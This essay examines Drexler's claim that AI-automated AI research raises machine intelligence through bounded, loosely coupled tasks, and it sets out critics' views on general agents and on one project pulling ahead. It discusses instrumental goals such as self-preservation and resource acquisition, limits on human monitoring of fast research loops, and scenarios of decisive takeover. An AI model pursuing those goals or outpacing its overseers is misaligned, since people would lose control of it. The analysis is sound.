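# Whether AI-driven AI research raises machine intelligence as a system-wide tendency, and whether its tasks are bounded

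## What the claim says and where it comes from

Recursive improvement is a loop in which better artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that machine intelligence rises because a whole field improves its technology through many limited pieces of work, without any single system needing to pursue its own improvement. Much of the writing on recursive improvement has instead centred on a single machine that redesigns itself.

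The claim appears in two short passages in section 19.7 of Drexler's report. Under the heading "cognitive enhancement", he wrote that "at a global level" AI-supported progress in AI can lead to more intelligent systems. AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of producing better AI systems, from choosing ideas to running training and analysing results. He wrote that most AI R&D tasks are bounded in scope and duration and are "more-or-less orthogonal to application-level tasks", meaning that they have little to do with the jobs people give the finished systems. Under the heading "technological perfection", he wrote that competition drives improvement in both hardware and software. He argued that this enormous effort, looked at closely, breaks down into many "loosely-coupled R&D tasks", which are also limited in scope and duration.

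Drexler wrote that "most" AI R&D tasks are bounded, but did not use that qualifier for the tasks of hardware and software competition. In section 19.7 he used "loosely coupled" only for competition, though in an earlier chapter he also applied it to AI R&D, giving training algorithms, benchmarks, the search for better network designs and chip design as examples. He wrote that AI-supported progress "can" yield more intelligent systems, without saying how fast. In workshop slides from January 2019, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he more bluntly described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate" and said that automating AI R&D leads to recursive technology improvement.

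### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of the loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who predicted in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The philosopher David Chalmers quotes and reconstructs the argument in *The Singularity* (2010).

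Chalmers argues that the process repeats. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed it, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, so intelligence keeps rising if every machine does what it is capable of.

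The argument assumes that intelligence is a single quantity on which one can compare different systems, and that nothing stops the machines from using their abilities. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention among the things that might stop them. The argument also does not establish how fast progress would be, so an explosion in the strict sense, where each round of progress is faster than the last, requires a further premise about speed. Chalmers treats growth in intelligence and growth in speed as logically independent. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

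In this reasoning each machine builds another, so none has to alter itself. Drexler accepts that AI-enabled AI development could lead to an intelligence explosion, but he objects to the habit of identifying that process with one goal-directed, self-transforming system, which he calls an "AGI agent" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Good's version also has a designer that outdoes people at everything, whereas in Drexler's, many systems share the design work and none of them needs to be competent at everything.

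### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

The headings "cognitive enhancement" and "technological perfection" come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve other goals, as people earn money to buy things. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Drexler illustrates the point by recalling a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could pursue it by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

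Bostrom named five such goals. Drexler, working from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described how each could arise with no such agent in charge.

| Goal | Bostrom: why an agent would pursue it | Drexler: how it arises across a system |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can keep working towards its goal | Software best avoids the scrapheap by providing valuable services |
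| Goal-content integrity | An agent that keeps its present goal is more likely to achieve it | Separate security services protect software from corruption, and still allow upgrades |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | AI-supported research makes more intelligent systems possible |
| Technological perfection | Better technology turns given inputs into valued outputs more efficiently | Competition improves hardware and software |
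| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any goal | Systems gain resources by selling services, or by theft and fraud |

Bostrom placed limits on both of the goals that concern research. Gaining intelligence takes time, effort and storage, and an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need of its own. He expected an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly in the special case where its goals are fairly unbounded and it has a chance to become the first superintelligence, and so to shape the future as it prefers. Adopting better technology also requires resources, including those needed to learn to use it and to fit it to existing technology. These limits are fairly consistent with Drexler's view. An agent that can hire intelligence has less reason to improve its own, and whoever supplies the service does the improving instead.

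### Tropisms, and an economy without a will

Drexler calls these system-wide tendencies "tropisms". In biology, a tropism is a growth movement in response to a stimulus, such as a shoot bending towards light. Drexler uses the word for a direction in which a whole field or economy moves, even if no participant aims at it, because of what he calls "local functional incentives". For example, programmers automated the calculation of gradients, the quantities that tell a training procedure how to adjust a neural network. Researchers had previously derived them by hand for each family of models. In his later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler credits this automation with helping to open neural networks to a far wider group of people. A programmer who only wanted to avoid tedious algebra could still have pushed the field in that direction.

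Drexler draws a comparison with the global economy. Its participants protect themselves, improve their technology and acquire resources, and the combined result can look like the work of a single purpose. He grants that it can be useful to speak of the economy's "will", but denies that this is equivalent to an agent's will. An economy does not form a plan and then choose actions to carry it out. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that a technology base is likewise not in itself an agent, and that agents are among its products.

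The comparison shows only that a general rise in machine intelligence is not, by itself, evidence that some machine is seeking it. An economy has no will, but it contains firms and governments that do, and Drexler expects human organisations, and perhaps AI agents, to pursue Bostrom's goals "hotly" with the help of AI services (his term for systems that deliver limited results with limited time and resources). A tropism may also be very strong, and if no one decided on it, no one can end it by changing their mind. Whether bounded tasks also keep the individual systems free of such goals is a separate question.

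### How a frontier model is made

The claim is about the research work that produces frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Before training one, engineers gather data and prepare the computers, while researchers run small experiments to choose the model's architecture (the arrangement of its computations), data mixture and training settings.

The next stage is pre-training, in which a large neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text, and often of images or sound, across an enormous collection of examples. This can take thousands of chips weeks or months. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use, so developers usually train it further on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader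 may be a program that checks whether code runs correctly, or another model trained to predict what people prefer.

Evaluation means testing what the model can do and how safely it behaves, often on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers evaluate the model throughout training and at the end. Serving means running the finished model for users. It needs its own engineering because a small saving per request adds up over billions of requests. Developers also draw on users' complaints and successes when they build the next model.

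*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of AI development by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the labour differently, into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next. Both occur at every stage from pre-training to serving.

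### Four claims in one

Drexler's two passages, read with his chapter on AI R&D, combine four claims:

- **System-level growth:** AI-supported research raises the level of machine intelligence across the whole system.
- **Boundedness:** most AI R&D tasks have a limited scope, a limited duration and a recognisable end.
- **Loose coupling:** people or machines can do these tasks mostly independently, because a change in one seldom forces changes in the others.
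- **Independence from application:** the tasks are mostly separate from the jobs for which people use AI.

Any part of the claim can be true while another is false. Suppose a company gives one AI agent a standing order to make the next model better, with no deadline or list of tasks. Machine intelligence might rise quickly, which would make the part about system-level growth true, but the agent's task would be unbounded.

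A task can be bounded and still be tightly coupled to other tasks. For example, choosing a tokenizer, the component that splits text into the fragments a language model reads, is a bounded task that a small team can finish in weeks. But a laboratory that changes its tokenizer late may have to repeat much of the pre-training, and then the reinforcement learning and evaluation that depend on it.

A firm might write reinforcement-learning exercises for its customers, with one team for tax returns and another for chip layouts. The teams could go a year without speaking to each other, so their tasks are loosely coupled, but each team's tasks are closely tied to its application.

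Research on training methods may be remote from every customer's job and still do little for general intelligence, for instance if the methods improve only what researchers know how to score. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence. This is compatible with Drexler's claim, which is qualified by "can", but it conflicts with the inference that superintelligence will follow shortly after AI research is automated.

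A task can have a clear end and still be huge, so calling its duration "limited" tells the reader very little about it. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* considered software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need little new thinking. It forecast that by the end of 2026 AI systems would complete half of such tasks at lengths that would take a skilled person years or even decades.

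The claim is also ambiguous about whether tasks are bounded or merely could be. In his summary of section 19, Drexler wrote that essentially all practical tasks "are (or can be)" bounded. The standing order to the agent above counts against "are" but not against "can be", since the company could have broken the order into smaller jobs, though this might have been slower. Evidence that developers organise research differently would refute a forecast of how they will organise it, but not necessarily an argument about how they ought to.

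### Three meanings of "most"

Drexler did not specify how to measure "most". Tasks can be measured by number, working time, or contribution to progress, and the results can differ widely. For example, a laboratory might complete 1,000 tasks in a year, of which 990 are bounded jobs of one day each and ten are open-ended investigations of 200 days each. The bounded jobs make up 99 percent of the tasks but only 33 percent of the working time (990 of 2,990 days). If the ten investigations also produce four fifths of the year's progress, the bounded jobs contribute only 20 percent of it.

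The task count is the weakest of these measures, because a manager who splits one job into twenty tickets raises the number of bounded tasks without changing the work. Working time is more reliable, but automation distorts it. Once machines finish the bounded jobs in minutes, open-ended work fills people's working day, even if the mix of tasks in the research hasn't changed.

Contribution matters most for the pace of progress and is the hardest to establish. Anthropic estimates that direction-setting, or choosing what to work on, makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. It says that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the architecture behind current frontier models, arrive years apart, and that progress in between is mostly incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If those increments are bounded tasks, they may account for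 most progress as well as most labour. But Anthropic also acknowledges the natural objection that choosing the problems matters most, and direction-setting's small share of the hours does not answer that objection.

Contributions also can't always be divided into shares. When progress needs both a good idea and well-run tests of it, removing either one removes the whole gain, so either could be given all the credit. It is more useful to ask how much progress would slow if open-ended work stayed at human speed while machines did the bounded tasks almost instantly.

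## The view that AI progress is a distributed process of bounded tasks

Drexler argued that machines can take over AI research one task at a time, and that this is enough to produce recursive improvement. In 2019 he expected fundamental innovations, such as new architectures and new kinds of problems for automated searches, to depend on human insight for some time.

This argument is part of Drexler's broader framework, Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task done for a client, either a person or another program, such as translating a book or finding good settings for a training run. In this framework, the range of services keeps growing and includes the development of new services. Drexler regards that as a form of general intelligence, because a pool of systems that can produce a competent system for any new job can collectively do any job. In his January 2019 slides, he labelled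 the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He was describing how people were already developing AI and recommending that they continue that way.

### From separate tasks to recursive improvement

Drexler's argument starts from a short syllogism:

1. Advances in AI will let machines gradually automate and speed up all human tasks.
2. The AI R&D tasks that machines do not yet perform are human tasks.
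3. Therefore, advances in AI will let machines gradually automate and speed up all AI R&D tasks.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the first premise. Drexler offers that premise as a hypothesis for people who take advanced AI seriously. People who expect superintelligence can hardly reject it, though it is open to rejection by anyone who thinks machines will never match people at choosing research problems.

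In his 2018 talk, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that one laborious part of AI development would require human judgement. He replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind researchers then published a paper showing how to outperform people at selecting hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training. This is a good example of machines taking over a task that was thought to need people. But choices of hyperparameters are easy to score by training the model and measuring the result, so the example is weaker evidence that machines can take over tasks where nobody knows how to score success.

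The syllogism leaves open how many systems would do the work. Drexler next argues that no task in AI R&D requires universal competence, so specialised systems can take over different tasks at different times. Drexler compares this with human expertise. Organic chemists and financial managers can train in parallel because their fields depend little on each other, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues also favour specialisation in a 2026 paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. In the abstract, which appears in New Savanna's *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026), they call AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI.

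Drexler then argues that improving AI systems is bounded work. If a task is bounded, then designing a system to do it, with given computing resources and within an acceptably short time, is also bounded. So is designing a system that designs such systems, and so on. The argument resembles mathematical induction, in that boundedness holds at every level if it carries over from each level to the next.

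This works only if someone sets a budget and a deadline at each level. It also limits each round of improvement but not the number of rounds, so a laboratory could commission bounded improvements indefinitely. Drexler accepts this and relies on it. He expects automation to raise the amount of AI progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound", even though each task ends.

The process becomes recursive because AI R&D produces the tools used to build AI. This doesn't require any tool to improve itself. Drexler expects people's work to shift over time from technical implementation to describing tasks and evaluating results.

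### Why not put the whole process inside one agent?

The alternative is an AGI agent that does its own research and rewrites itself. Drexler argues that this only looks simpler, because the agent would still have to develop algorithms, build test sets and compare designs, or do something equivalent. Putting these functions inside one agent does not simplify them, and requiring them to be tightly integrated and autonomous makes the engineering harder.

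Drexler also argues that the technology behind a self-improving agent would speed up research before anyone could build the agent itself. A system that can improve itself must be able to build AI systems. Its developers would already have worked with weaker predecessors that had some of this ability, and would naturally have applied them to ordinary development tasks. Developers could still package the technology as an agent, but he sees little reason to, because people want services from AI, no single service needs every competence, and separate components are easier to test and reuse.

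Strange Cities' *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists among Drexler's insights that recursive improvement looks "much more inevitable" than recursive self-improvement. This is reasonable, because a self-improving agent is only one way AI could improve recursively. But it does not show that such an agent is unlikely.

The argument about boundaries shows that a self-improving agent would need all the functions of a research process, but not that developers would have to assemble them from specialised parts. Training one large model on varied data can give it many abilities at once, and *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the 2019 report neglected such models.

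### Development, service and basic research

Drexler distinguishes developing a system from providing a service with it. An online translation system does not need to contain the machinery that built it. Developers can use far more computing power to build the system than any one translation requires, and can test a fixed version before releasing it.

The separation also lets developers pool experience. In Drexler's example, *N* self-driving cars send their data to one development centre. This cuts both the time needed to gather a given amount of experience and each car's share of the training cost to 1/*N* of what they would be for a single car. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. Drexler accepts that one system can both learn and act, but he argues that combining the two is optional and often less efficient.

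His other distinction is between basic research and applications. Basic research produces algorithms, training methods, components and research tools, while applications use them to do things in the world. Only basic research has to be inside the recursive loop, because its products are what speed up further research. People can be involved in that loop in three ways:

- **Participation** means carrying out a step of the research, which can delay the next step.
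- **Guidance** means setting objectives and assessing results.
- **Monitoring** means watching information flows, the use of resources and the capabilities of new components, so that people can intervene if necessary.

Drexler concludes that basic research could run very fast with little human participation and still remain under human guidance and monitoring. For example, if an automated system tests 10,000 variants of a training method overnight, a researcher could set the objective in the evening and read the results in the morning without slowing the system down, as having to approve each variant would. Applications need more human involvement, but he does not regard this as a hindrance, since finding out what people want is part of developing them.

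This shows that oversight need not delay research, but not that it would work. If the loop produces results faster than people can understand them, they must either slow it down or rely on other AI systems to check it. Drexler explicitly leaves aside what kinds of misbehaviour might occur and what monitoring they would require. The distinction also concerns what research produces, but a research system may affect the world while it is working, for example through the computers it can access.

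### One release cycle, task by task

A company preparing a new release of a model that writes code could divide the work into five tasks. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Task | Input | Output | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Licensed code and a list of the last release's common mistakes | 200,000 programming exercises with automatic tests | All the exercises pass quality checks, or the budget runs out |
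| Training method | A small model, sample exercises and 20 candidate methods | A recipe with recommended settings | The team has tried every candidate, or four weeks have passed |
| Evaluation | A description of what the release should do, and later the trained model | A test suite, then a report on scores and failures | Every test has run the planned number of times |
| Training run | The exercises, the recipe and reserved chips | The trained model | The run reaches its planned length, or engineers abandon it |
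| Serving | The approved model and targets for speed and cost | A working service for customers | The service meets its targets in a trial |

Each task produces a definite output, so different systems can do different tasks. One program could write exercises and discard any with broken tests while another searches for a good training method, and neither would depend on how the other works.

The division is less tidy in practice. Setting up the service has a clear end, but running it continues until the company withdraws the model, although one can still treat each customer request, check and upgrade as a separate bounded task. Evaluation starts before the training run and finishes after it, and the data team may have more work to do if the results are poor. The new training recipe might also need longer exercises than the data team has prepared. Drexler describes the stages of development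 as iterative and overlapping, so his argument does not require the tasks to form a neat sequence.

The table also leaves out the decision about what the new release should be good at, though Drexler counts choosing tasks as part of development. The decision has a recognisable end, but no test suite can show straight away whether it was right.

After releasing the model, the company can use it in the next cycle to write exercises, repair failed training runs and analyse test results. The model helps create a better successor without changing itself. OpenAI has already done something like this. It described GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026, as "instrumental in creating itself". According to Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop*, OpenAI used the model to debug its own training runs, manage its deployment and diagnose failures in its evaluations. These are separate jobs within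 a release cycle, so the case fits Drexler's account fairly well, despite OpenAI's wording.

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" in a more demanding sense, to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. It says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. A company could reach full autonomy by delegating one task after another, and finally the choice of goals and the coordination of the work. Drexler's distributed process could therefore lead to a system that he considers unnecessary.

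### Reducing friction, and coordinating the tools

Drexler returned to the subject in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay published after early June 2025. He describes the basic mechanism as "systemic friction reduction". Many tools each remove some of the labour or expense of research, so researchers can work faster and attempt more ambitious projects.

One example is hyperparameter search. Trying every combination of settings on a grid could take thousands of full training runs. Better methods choose which combinations to try and can abandon poor ones early, and Drexler says they often reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten or more. Another example is software that writes GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. A faster kernel can make a new architecture practical at a large scale. Improvements to coding, data preparation or experiment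 tracking help many areas of research at once, though unequally.

Drexler says that relaxing a single bottleneck brings only incremental change, while breaking all of them would be revolutionary. Suppose the release cycle's five tasks take ten days each and must happen one after another, for a total of 50 days. If one task becomes instantaneous, the cycle takes 40 days and is 1.25 times as fast. If four do, it takes ten days and is five times as fast. Any further speedup has to come from the fifth task, so if that is open-ended work that only people can do, the gain stops at fivefold.

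Someone or something also has to coordinate these tools. Drexler answers that coordinating them "is itself a task", so the process does not depend on any one tool being general. In 2019, Drexler argued that the skills needed to manage a project overlap only a little with the specialist knowledge needed to carry it out. For example, the manager of a chemical plant does not have to be its best chemist.

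Drexler gives general models a larger role in his recent writing. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* says language models have "a more integrated kind of generality", which helps them understand tasks, judge results and use other tools. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, a June 2025 post in his newsletter AI Prospects, he describes models that direct specialised agents, and writes that even being a generalist is becoming a specialised role.

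I'd expect the dispute to turn on this role. -

Calling coordination a task makes it plausible that machines can do it, but does not show that the task is narrow or bounded. The coordinator of a release cycle must know enough to tell whether a poor score comes from the data or the training method, and its work continues for as long as the company keeps releasing models. A system that held this job permanently, with authority over all the others, would look much like a general agent, while one whose authority ended with each release would fit Drexler's model better.

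### Which steps are empirical

Readers can assess the syllogism, the induction about bounded design tasks and the point about boundaries by checking whether their conclusions follow. All three arguments are conditional, however, and Drexler's forecast also depends on several assumptions about the world.

| Empirical assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Machines can learn every AI R&D task | Choosing research problems stays beyond them |
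| The tasks are loosely coupled | Changes to one part regularly force teams to redo others |
| Specialised systems compete well with general ones | One general model does most of the tasks better or more cheaply |
| Developers prefer separate, testable components | Competition leads them to give one agent control of the whole process |
| Basic research can stay apart from applications | Research systems cause harm while doing research |

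Drexler supports the first assumption with 2017 research in which machines found better network designs and training algorithms. This shows that automation had begun, but people still had to define what the machines searched through. He supports loose coupling mostly with examples of separate tasks, and does not measure how often a change in one affects another.

The view depends more on the tasks being loosely coupled than on specialised models outperforming general ones. If general models perform better, a laboratory could still assign separate bounded tasks to copies of a general model. AI would then improve recursively without a self-improving agent, and only Drexler's expectation about specialisation would be wrong. If the tasks are tightly coupled, however, dividing the work would bring much less benefit.

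### What Drexler concedes

Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe AI services and unsafe AGI agents. In his 2018 talk, he said that many useful services are agents, including self-driving cars, which have to plan and make decisions. He focuses on whether their tasks and goals are bounded.

Drexler also accepts that a system made of limited parts can be dangerous. He warns that "tightly coupled configurations" of R&D components might produce radically unsafe behaviour that nobody intended. Testing each component separately could miss this, since the problem would come from how the components interact.

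A distributed process does not guarantee that power stays distributed. A group whose proprietary tools sharply accelerate its research could pull far ahead of its competitors. Drexler argues that the research could still consist of the same kinds of task inside a single organisation. In a footnote to *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he discusses the suggestion that today's varied AI systems will collapse into a single powerful agent. He thinks the efforts to oppose this are "probably adequate", so he is relying on people's choices as well as on the structure of research.

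Drexler's most important concession is that AI services would make AGI agents easier to build, because services that can develop almost any AI system can also develop a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals. He thinks AGI will probably be built unless someone actively prevents it, because so many people want to create it. He expects advanced services to exist by then and hopes they will help people control it.

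## The view that improvement will concentrate in general agents

A general agent is a single AI system that plans and acts across many kinds of task with little direction. Drexler expects general agents to arrive after advanced AI services and to add little to what those services can do. His critics think that general agents would overtake the services and do most of the work of improving AI.

Improvement could concentrate within a laboratory, if one general system did the research that Drexler expected many specialised systems to share, or across the world, if one project improved so fast that its rivals could not keep up. The first could happen without the second if, for example, ten competing companies each relied on their own general agent.

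The critics accept much of Drexler's forecast. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, was sympathetic to the idea that services will replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report the same month, also expected services to come first. Both thought that more unified systems would later outperform these services. Ngo objects that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

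### Choosing and joining the tasks

Ngo argued that even with plenty of effective modules, combining them to do something new requires a broad understanding of the world. He called the system that would combine them an overseer. Its training would probably need arbitrarily long episodes (complete attempts at a task), because it would have to carry out complex plans and monitor the results. The overseer could be a general agent even if every system below it were narrow. Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services too, and that they would mainly disagree about how well the split version could compete.

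Shah described one way to split a long project into bounded jobs. A plan maker thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and a plan executor carries out its next step. In AI research, one copy of a model could choose this week's experiments and leave written records for the copy that chooses next week's.

Ngo's argument holds only if this relay does clearly worse than a system that stays with the project throughout. The relay might do worse if the records leave out something important, such as a hunch about why a training run failed. If good records are enough, the coordination never ends but no single coordinator has to be permanent, just as a company can keep running while its managers change.

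Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) raises a related doubt about tasks with few precedents, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People approach these with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects, and a system trained only on past cases would have too little to learn from. Drexler agrees that such work may require relatively complete models of the world and the ability to learn on the fly, but he still calls it a service, so he treats the task as bounded even though the system doing it is not narrow. Alexander was unsure whether he was right.

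### Shared abilities and shared context

While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. People also use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. Ngo argued that if AI services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to put them in one system, especially one that could learn new tasks without retraining.

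Replying to a similar argument in an exchange with Shah, Drexler said he expected direct links between competencies such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek to be sparse because of the nature of the tasks, not the limits of the human mind. Shah suspected that human limits were the cause, but admitted he didn't know how to argue for this. A reader of Shah's summary suggested training one network to play a video game and another to translate Greek, connecting their internal layers, and seeing whether training strengthens the connections.

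The tasks within AI research, though, have more in common than Drexler's examples do. Diagnosing a failed training run, preparing data and designing an evaluation all require programming, statistics and knowledge of how neural networks behave. A laboratory that trained a separate system for each task would have to teach the same skills and knowledge several times. The case for sharing training across tasks is therefore stronger within AI R&D than across the whole economy.

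Whether improvement concentrates in general agents also depends on cost. A general model holds much knowledge that any one job does not use, and larger models cost more to run. For a job that recurs millions of times, such as filtering web pages for training data, a small specialised model may be the better choice even if a general one is slightly more accurate. For varied work in which each task comes up only once or twice, building a specialised model would rarely be worth the effort.

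Ngo also argued from precedent, saying that the only general intelligence we know of is our own, and that humans are individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Shah thought the history of technology was a better guide than evolution. Ngo answered that the history of technology also has no example of a distributed system capable of every human task.

Strange Cities describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as central to Drexler's thinking. Alexander illustrates the idea by comparing evolution, which had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, with engineers, who built the car, the crane and the gun separately. The comparison works less well for thinking, since the skills needed to read a paper and criticise an experiment overlap far more than a crane and a gun do.

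### End-to-end training

Engineers can build an AI system from parts they understand and specify what passes between them. They can also train the whole system at once on the final result and let the training procedure work out the internal divisions, which is called end-to-end training. In 2019 Ngo observed that end-to-end training was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks. He attributed this to people not being smart enough to know how the best cognitive structures work.

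Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others, though he had no objection to modules themselves. Without that requirement, he pointed out, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

Shah made a similar argument from computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems had overtaken structured ones. He claimed that with enough computation, data and model capacity, an integrated system will beat a collection of modules at any particular task. He limited this claim to the kinds of cases the system was trained on, and accepted that structured systems work better on unfamiliar ones.

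Two years later, Shah forecast that structured systems would, at any given time, do the most complex tasks that anyone could automate. End-to-end systems would later take over those tasks, while structured systems moved on to harder ones. This is because structured systems do better when data and computation are scarce, and harder tasks need more of both before end-to-end training works better. He expected this pattern to last until AI reached roughly human level. AI research is among the hardest things to automate, so Shah's forecast implies that Drexler's picture could stay accurate for AI research longer than for almost any other work.

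Drexler objected that a broad set of tasks has many different ends, so developers cannot train one system "end to end" on all of them. Pre-training has weakened this objection considerably, because training on a single objective improves translation, programming and scientific reasoning together.

The objection still applies to the research process as a whole. To train a research organisation end to end, developers would have to run it, measure how good its next model was, adjust every part and start again. Each attempt could take months and yield one score. In the same time, developers can score thousands of attempts at an hour-long coding task. End-to-end training will favour a general research agent only if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, or if developers find quick measurements that reliably predict long-term results.

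In an intermediate design, several services, such as a translator and a typing corrector, could share one language model and send their errors back to improve it. Shah broadly accepted this, but warned that the shared model's internal representations would become harder for people to interpret. Integration would gain some of its efficiency by reducing the transparency that Drexler wanted from separate services.

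### Competition and autonomy

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen compares tools, which give people information to act on, with agents, which act on their own. He argues that agents will surpass tools in both economic value and intelligence.

The economic argument is that human involvement causes delay. If a person takes up half the time of each trading decision, a faster algorithm can at most double the speed of the decision, just as the slowest task limits the speed of a release cycle. The better the algorithm becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person.

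Branwen's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players chose among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong part of the screen, and people now mostly prepare openings in advance. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it was easy to tell when people had stopped helping. In research, it may take years to find out whether a person's choice of direction was useful.

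*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that laboratories are trying to make AI more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

Branwen argues that agents have an advantage over tools in intelligence because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1 above which a chemical becomes toxic, to within 0.001. It needs on the order of 1,000 test results if the points are random, but only about ten if it can choose each point, because it can then halve the remaining range every time. Branwen extends this to choosing training data, computation, network designs and experiments. He also notes that an agent can always refrain from acting, so one with enough data to learn when to refrain should at least match a tool.

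Branwen makes a strong argument against forbidding AI systems to act, but Drexler never proposed that, and his bounded services include agents. The search for the toxic cut-off is bounded, since it ends after about ten tests. Branwen's examples show that autonomy helps within a task, but they don't show whether the task should have an end.

Open-ended agents would have the advantage only if the benefit of autonomy kept growing as assignments became longer and broader. Ngo suggested that it might, because a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it. The systems could then merge into one with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

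Shah doubted that keeping a person in charge would slow a company down much, because the AI adviser would do most of the thinking and the person would only have to check that its advice made sense. Ngo replied that the AI would then effectively be the chief executive, and people would act as the board of directors does today. I think Ngo is right about who would run the company, though a board can still set limits and dismiss an executive.

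### How one project could pull ahead

Even if general agents do the research, many companies could improve their agents at a similar pace. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains how one project might leave the others behind. The argument depends mainly on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further an AI system improves when it applies its improved abilities to AI design.

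Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the total doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the total every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on its return. An AI system that rewrites its software, or buys time on more computers, can complete a round of improvement much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

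He expects high returns because human progress has compounded even though no one could enlarge or speed up the human brain, whereas an AI system could reinvest in its own hardware and algorithms. But high returns do not by themselves produce a single winner, because improvements can spread. He points out that China was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia by 3 percent, because China could cheaply import existing knowledge. Early humans, by contrast, kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never spread to the chimpanzees.

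Yudkowsky sets out two extreme scenarios, which differ in several ways:

| | One project pulls ahead | Projects advance together |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to exchange improvements | Similar enough to trade code and algorithms |
| Leading projects | Few, and secretive | Many, and willing to sell innovations |
| Main source of improvement | The leading system's work on itself | The wider economy and published research |
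| Very large systems | Stay unified as they grow | Split into parts with their own goals |
| Small leads | Grow into decisive ones | Shrink as others catch up |

The last row depends heavily on how fast capability grows. Suppose two projects follow the same exponential growth curve and one is 30 days behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(30/365), or about 1.06. If it doubles every week, the factor is 2^(30/7), or almost 20. For one project to win, its doubling time has to be short compared with the time its rivals need to copy or rediscover its methods.

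Yudkowsky leaned towards the single-project scenario, mostly because he expected very large returns. He conceded that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing algorithms, and that this and an argument by Robin Hanson had made the distributed scenario more plausible to him. He also used the word "agency" to include well-coordinated groups of agents, so his argument doesn't strictly depend on one general agent. A well-coordinated collection of services inside one company could pull ahead in the same way.

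Conditions in 2026 are mixed. There are few leading laboratories, and they keep many of their methods secret, as in the first scenario. But they build on the same basic architecture and often arrive at similar techniques, which makes it easier to catch up.

### Hanson's case for many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog in 2008. According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual AI revolution in which different people invent and improve various technologies, each a starting point for others, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

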